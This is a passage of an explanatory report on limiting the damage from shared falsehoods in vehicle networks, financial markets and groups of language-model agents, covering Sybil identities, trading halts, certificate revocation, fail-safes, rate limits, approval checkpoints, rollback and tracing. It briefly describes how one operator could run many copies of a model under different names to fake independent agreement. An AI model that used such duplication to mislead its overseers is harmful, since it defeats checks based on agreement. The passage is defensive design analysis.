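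Sometimes no rule can settle a conflict between sources. If one vehicle reports a car around a bend and the only other vehicle with a view reports an empty road, the receiver has no majority to follow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can leave such a conflict unresolved when the two senders have similar records. The same limit applied to Zhou and colleagues' flat arrangement of language-model agents, whose second route helped only while it carried unaltered evidence.

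### One sender with many identities

An attacker can imitate independent sources by using several identities, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. In *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control*, Płaczek and Bernas (2017) consider an attacker who creates many false vehicles to influence traffic lights. The false vehicles can confirm one another's reports, so a count of the messages received shows strong agreement.

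Fake identities also undermine Byzantine agreement, which requires more than two-thirds of participants to be honest. Seven honest vehicles can therefore tolerate three faulty participants but not four, and a single attacker could create all four.

The usual defence is to make identities hard to obtain. Shen and colleagues assume that a credential system ties each sender to one physical vehicle, so their detection rates do not apply to an attacker with many valid identities. Language-model agents are easier to duplicate than vehicles, since an operator can start a hundred copies of one model under different names.

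Sources with different names can also have a common origin that isn't apparent, even when nobody intends to deceive. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Buying both models would therefore have added almost no diversity.

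Physical evidence is harder to fake in large numbers than messages are. If an attacker invents 20 vehicles by radio, a roadside camera will not show them. But the attacker can still claim that they are beyond the camera's range.

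## Limiting the damage after a falsehood is accepted

No check catches every falsehood, so designers also need ways to limit the harm from those that get through. The fastest methods work before anyone knows what is true. For example, an exchange can halt trading when a price falls too quickly, and a car can stop when it no longer receives radio messages.

### Trading halts

The fall in S&P 500 futures during the crash of 6 May 2010 ended with an automatic five-second trading pause. The exchange's software pauses trading when it calculates that the price would move too far if every waiting *stop order* (an instruction to sell once the price drops to a chosen level) took effect. The two US regulators reported that selling pressure eased and buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

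The recovery might have come without the pause, which covered only the futures. Some individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, which they could do because they had a record of every trade and authority over all of them.

From April 2013, US exchanges phased in price bands for individual shares. Software averages a share's price over the preceding five minutes and blocks trades too far from that average, normally 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade below $95. If the best offer to sell stays at $95 for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for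 the rest of the day at 20%.

A 10% price band would have stopped the 2008 fall in United's shares at about $10.67 instead of $3.00, at least until the first pause ended. But a five-minute pause starting at 10:57 would have ended about 14 minutes before Bloomberg reported the airline's denial, so traders would have had to set a new price without knowing whether the story was true. The false tweet of 2013 moved the Dow by only about 1%, far too little to trigger a market-wide halt.

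A halt can also speed up selling. Traders who expect one may sell early because they won't be able to sell during it, which pushes the price closer to the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Subrahmanyam derived it from a theoretical model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, also found in a model that a market-wide halt makes the price more likely to reach the limit.

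Events in China fit the theory. In January 2016, China's exchanges began halting trading for 15 minutes when a main share index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On 7 January, trading resumed after the first halt, and the index hit the second limit within about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that day. Prices might have fallen as far without it, but limits so close together gave traders an obvious reason to sell quickly.

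The US market-wide trading halts took effect four times in March 2020. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that they had calmed the market without causing harm. The group's members included the exchanges that ran the system. Every 7% fall had triggered a halt, so the group had no similar fall without a halt to compare.

Many simultaneous halts can cause further problems. On 24 August 2015, there were 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds, according to staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator. Each halt followed its rule, but many of the funds held baskets of shares, and traders found it hard to value a fund when halts left some of its shares without current prices.

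### From a misbehaviour report to a withdrawn certificate

V2X systems have a slower remedy, which excludes the sender of false messages instead of pausing the channel. Each vehicle signs its messages under *certificates*, digital credentials that show other vehicles it is authorised. A European standard, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), and CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021) describe the path from a suspicious message to a response:

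1. A car's software flags a message and decides whether to report it. Manufacturers choose the rule for that decision.
2. The software puts the original message and other evidence into a report, then signs and encrypts it. If two messages from one sender contradict each other, the report must contain both.
3. The car uploads the report when it has a connection, perhaps at home, at a charging station or in a garage. It does not wait for a decision.
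4. A central *misbehaviour authority* repeats the checks, combines reports about the same sender, and classifies that sender as faulty, malicious or genuine.
5. The authority asks the bodies that issue certificates to suspend or exclude the sender.

In the European design that the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium describes, a malicious vehicle can't obtain new certificates, but those it already holds remain valid until they expire. The US system uses a *revocation list* of certificates that other vehicles should reject. A list can take effect sooner, but every receiver has to download and process it. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) warns that a list with millions of entries could slow even the most capable equipment. The paper also describes an alternative in which vehicles store locked certificates and need regular codes to open them. The authority can then prevent a vehicle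 from unlocking more certificates by withholding its code.

Detection and response can take a week in total, according to 5GAA, but a driver or braking program has only a second or two to react. A sender broadcasting ten messages a second could send about six million false messages in that week. Withdrawing the sender's certificates protects vehicles that would have encountered it later, but not those that received its first messages. 5GAA accepts that doing nothing may be the right response to a problem that lasts less than a day.

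False accusations are a serious risk because honest cars will sometimes fail a plausibility check. The signed original message protects the accused by letting the authority confirm who sent it and run the check again. But if a report relies on the accuser's own camera, the authority cannot directly confirm that the camera was right. Several matching reports may also be wrong, because cars misled by the same false satellite signal could all accuse the same honest neighbour. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium says the authority must be able to withstand some false reports. It describes a protocol from SCA, a French research project, that excludes a malicious vehicle but first suspends a faulty one while the manufacturer and the certificate issuer investigate. The issuer may then exclude the faulty vehicle.

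A suspended vehicle can return automatically after a set time, after a remote test, or after a technician has inspected or repaired it. Reinstatement takes few resources with locked certificates but many more after full revocation. 5GAA notes that deployed systems lack rules for which conduct deserves which response, so their decisions may seem unfair.

Several European countries run V2X services under common specifications, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), but the EU's rules are incomplete. Rules proposed in 2019 never took effect because the Parliament and the Council objected, and the Commission planned to begin a study for new rules in 2026. The Commission publishes lists of trusted certificates on a website it describes as a pilot. ETSI has standardised the reports, but the European certificate policy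 leaves the requirements for the reporting system to a future version.

The United States has had a fuller design for longer. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) lists misbehaviour reporting and revocation among the system's four main uses. ISO/TC 204's summary of the current policy, *US SCMS Manager Policy*, includes misbehaviour authorities and revocation lists. According to USDOT's *V2X Security factsheet*, the system maintains a list of devices that have crossed a misbehaviour threshold. INTEGRITY Security Services (2020) announced a field test in which vehicle and roadside units detected misbehaviour, reported it and received a revocation list. This is good evidence that the whole process can work on real equipment, although it comes from the company that supplies the service. The test does not show how often or how quickly US operators revoke certificates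 in ordinary traffic.

### What vehicles do when messages stop

A vehicle that loses its channel needs a *fail-safe*, a rule for what to do without the missing information. The choice of rule matters most at traffic lights, where radio messages give a vehicle the signal's colour and the time of its next change.

*Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact...* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026) simulated a road in South Carolina where a transmitter flooded the channel for 100 seconds. The automated vehicles got the colour of traffic lights from radio messages, not cameras. After half a second without a valid message and a one-second handover, they followed one of two policies. Under the *controlled stop*, a vehicle braked gently and waited before the stop line until messages returned. Under *keep driving*, it followed traffic using its own sensors but had no information about the light's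 colour.

Bello and colleagues tested the two policies in every combination with six proportions of automated vehicles, from 10% to 90%, and four styles of human driving, from cautious to aggressive. They planned ten runs of each combination with the flood and ten without it, and completed 954 of the 960. They compared each attacked run with an unattacked run that had the same conditions and random seed.

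| Change caused by the flood | Controlled stop | Keep driving |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles running red lights | +12% (not significant) | +68% |
| Near-misses between crossing vehicles | −22% | −3% (not significant) |
| Critical share of rear-end conflicts | −2.7 points | −3.1 points |
| Hard braking | +18% (borderline) | +16% (not significant) |

The controlled stop was clearly better at keeping vehicles from running red lights, but it could not prevent every violation because some vehicles were already too close to the line to stop in time. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 60 metres to stop, covering 22.5 metres during the 1.5-second delay and 37.5 metres while braking at the simulated rate.

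Bello and colleagues attribute the fall in rear-end conflicts to shorter queues, because vehicles that lost the signal stopped less often at the lights. The fall does not mean that the flood made the road safer. Human driving style affected overall risk far more than the attack did. Among aggressive drivers, though, "keep driving" caused more hard braking nearby, which a test with only cautious drivers would miss.

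Fail-safes will also start when nobody is attacking. Without the flood, the share of signal messages that arrived fell from 61% to 26% as the proportion of automated vehicles rose from 10% to 90%, because more vehicles were competing for the channel. The flood reduced it further, to about 18%. These figures come from a simulated radio channel that still needs checking against real measurements, but if the pattern holds, fail-safes would start needlessly more often as more vehicles connect.

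A shared fail-safe can make many agents act alike. If one flood silences the channel for 50 vehicles with the same software, all 50 may begin to stop within about two seconds of each other, or all may continue towards a red light. Every automated vehicle in a run followed the same policy, so the experiment did not test whether a mix of policies would be safer. A mix would prevent identical reactions, but it could also put a car that keeps driving behind one that stops. Giving each car a second way to see the light, such as a camera, would remove more of the problem than mixing policies.

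Neither policy helps against false messages that arrive on time. A frozen signal controller that keeps broadcasting green will not trigger a car's fail-safe.

### Rate limits and rollback for language-model agents

A *rate limit* caps how much an agent can do in a given time. Limits on single agents give weak protection against a shared falsehood. Suppose 100 purchasing agents share a false price list, and each may place ten orders an hour. If someone discovers the error after half an hour, the agents may have placed 500 orders, although none has exceeded its limit. A cap of 50 orders an hour for the whole group would have kept the total to 25.

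Rate limits slow corrections as much as they slow errors. In the Aave incident, the 3% limit on increases kept the agent from entering the correct rate.

An *approval checkpoint* makes an agent wait for a person's approval before it acts. Reid and colleagues note that the software around a model can provide such checkpoints, but warn that the demands of oversight can outgrow people's ability to intervene. If each of 100 agents asks for approval every ten minutes, a single reviewer has six seconds per request. Reviewers can spend more time on each request if the checkpoints apply only to large or irreversible actions.

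Engineers also use "checkpoint" for a saved copy of a system's files and memory. *Rollback* restores a copy made before the falsehood entered. If the system saves a copy every hour and someone finds the error after six hours, rollback discards between six and seven hours of work, including whatever was correct. In the AI Village, restoring the agents' memories would have removed their notes about the missing mailing list, but the agents would have read the claim again unless the organisers had also removed it from the chat and shared files.

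Restoring the whole group at once probably helps. Banerjee and Moghaddas found peer influence among agents, so agents restored one at a time might soon adopt the claim again.

Some actions cannot be undone. An organisation can restore its own files, but it cannot withdraw an email that someone has read or force a supplier to cancel a purchase. More generally, Reid and colleagues say that an organisation can act alone when it governs every agent, needs agreed rules when several organisations share a system, and depends on public infrastructure when agents meet on the open internet. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a design for software that runs agents, proposes an undo function for reversible actions and limits on the damage that other actions could do.

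*Tracing* is more selective than rollback. Each agent records which claims it used for each result, so that when someone withdraws a claim, software can follow the links forward and list everything that relied on it. In the web-shop example, withdrawing the false claim about the payment service would flag the payment design and code but not the delivery pages. In Fayaz and colleagues' trading experiment, a trace of the false Kuwait story could have listed the notes that still contained it after the correction and the reasoning of the agents that repeated it. Like belief records, tracing works only if agents record where each claim came from.

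There is little direct evidence for these measures. Xie and colleagues tested a step close to rollback, in which software returned a message to its sender before the next agent read it. Their results support stopping an error early, but it is harder to undo work that several agents have already based on an error, and the amount to undo grows with delay. Rollback and tracing after a shared falsehood remain mainly recommendations for groups of language-model agents.

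### Speed, knowledge and needless triggers

| Measure | How soon it acts | What it needs to know | Harm of a needless trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second futures pause | At once | Prices and waiting orders | A very short delay | One crash, without a comparison |
| Price band and halt | Band at once, halt after 15 seconds | Recent prices | Other traders lose a price they need | Real use, with mixed results |
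| Certificate withdrawal | Up to a week or more | Who sent the false message | Other vehicles ignore an honest one | Field test of the chain |
| Controlled stop | About 1.5 seconds, plus braking | That messages have stopped | Blocked traffic and hard braking | Simulation |
| Group rate limit | Already in force | How many actions agents have taken | Slower work and corrections | Mainly recommended for agents |
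| Rollback | After discovery | When the falsehood entered | Loss of correct work | Cancelled trades in 2010; mainly recommended for agents |
| Tracing | After discovery | Which claim is false and what relied on it | Unnecessary rechecking | Mainly recommended |

The fast measures need little information, but they also stop correct activity. Certificate withdrawal, rollback and tracing can be more precise because they are used only after someone has identified the sender, the time or the claim.

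A fast measure is most useful when it gives people time to start a slower one. An operator who suspects that a price list is false could pause all purchases for ten minutes, trace the orders that used it, and cancel only those. But stopping a car on a motorway would be dangerous. A designer therefore has to decide in advance which action is safest when an agent does not know what is true.
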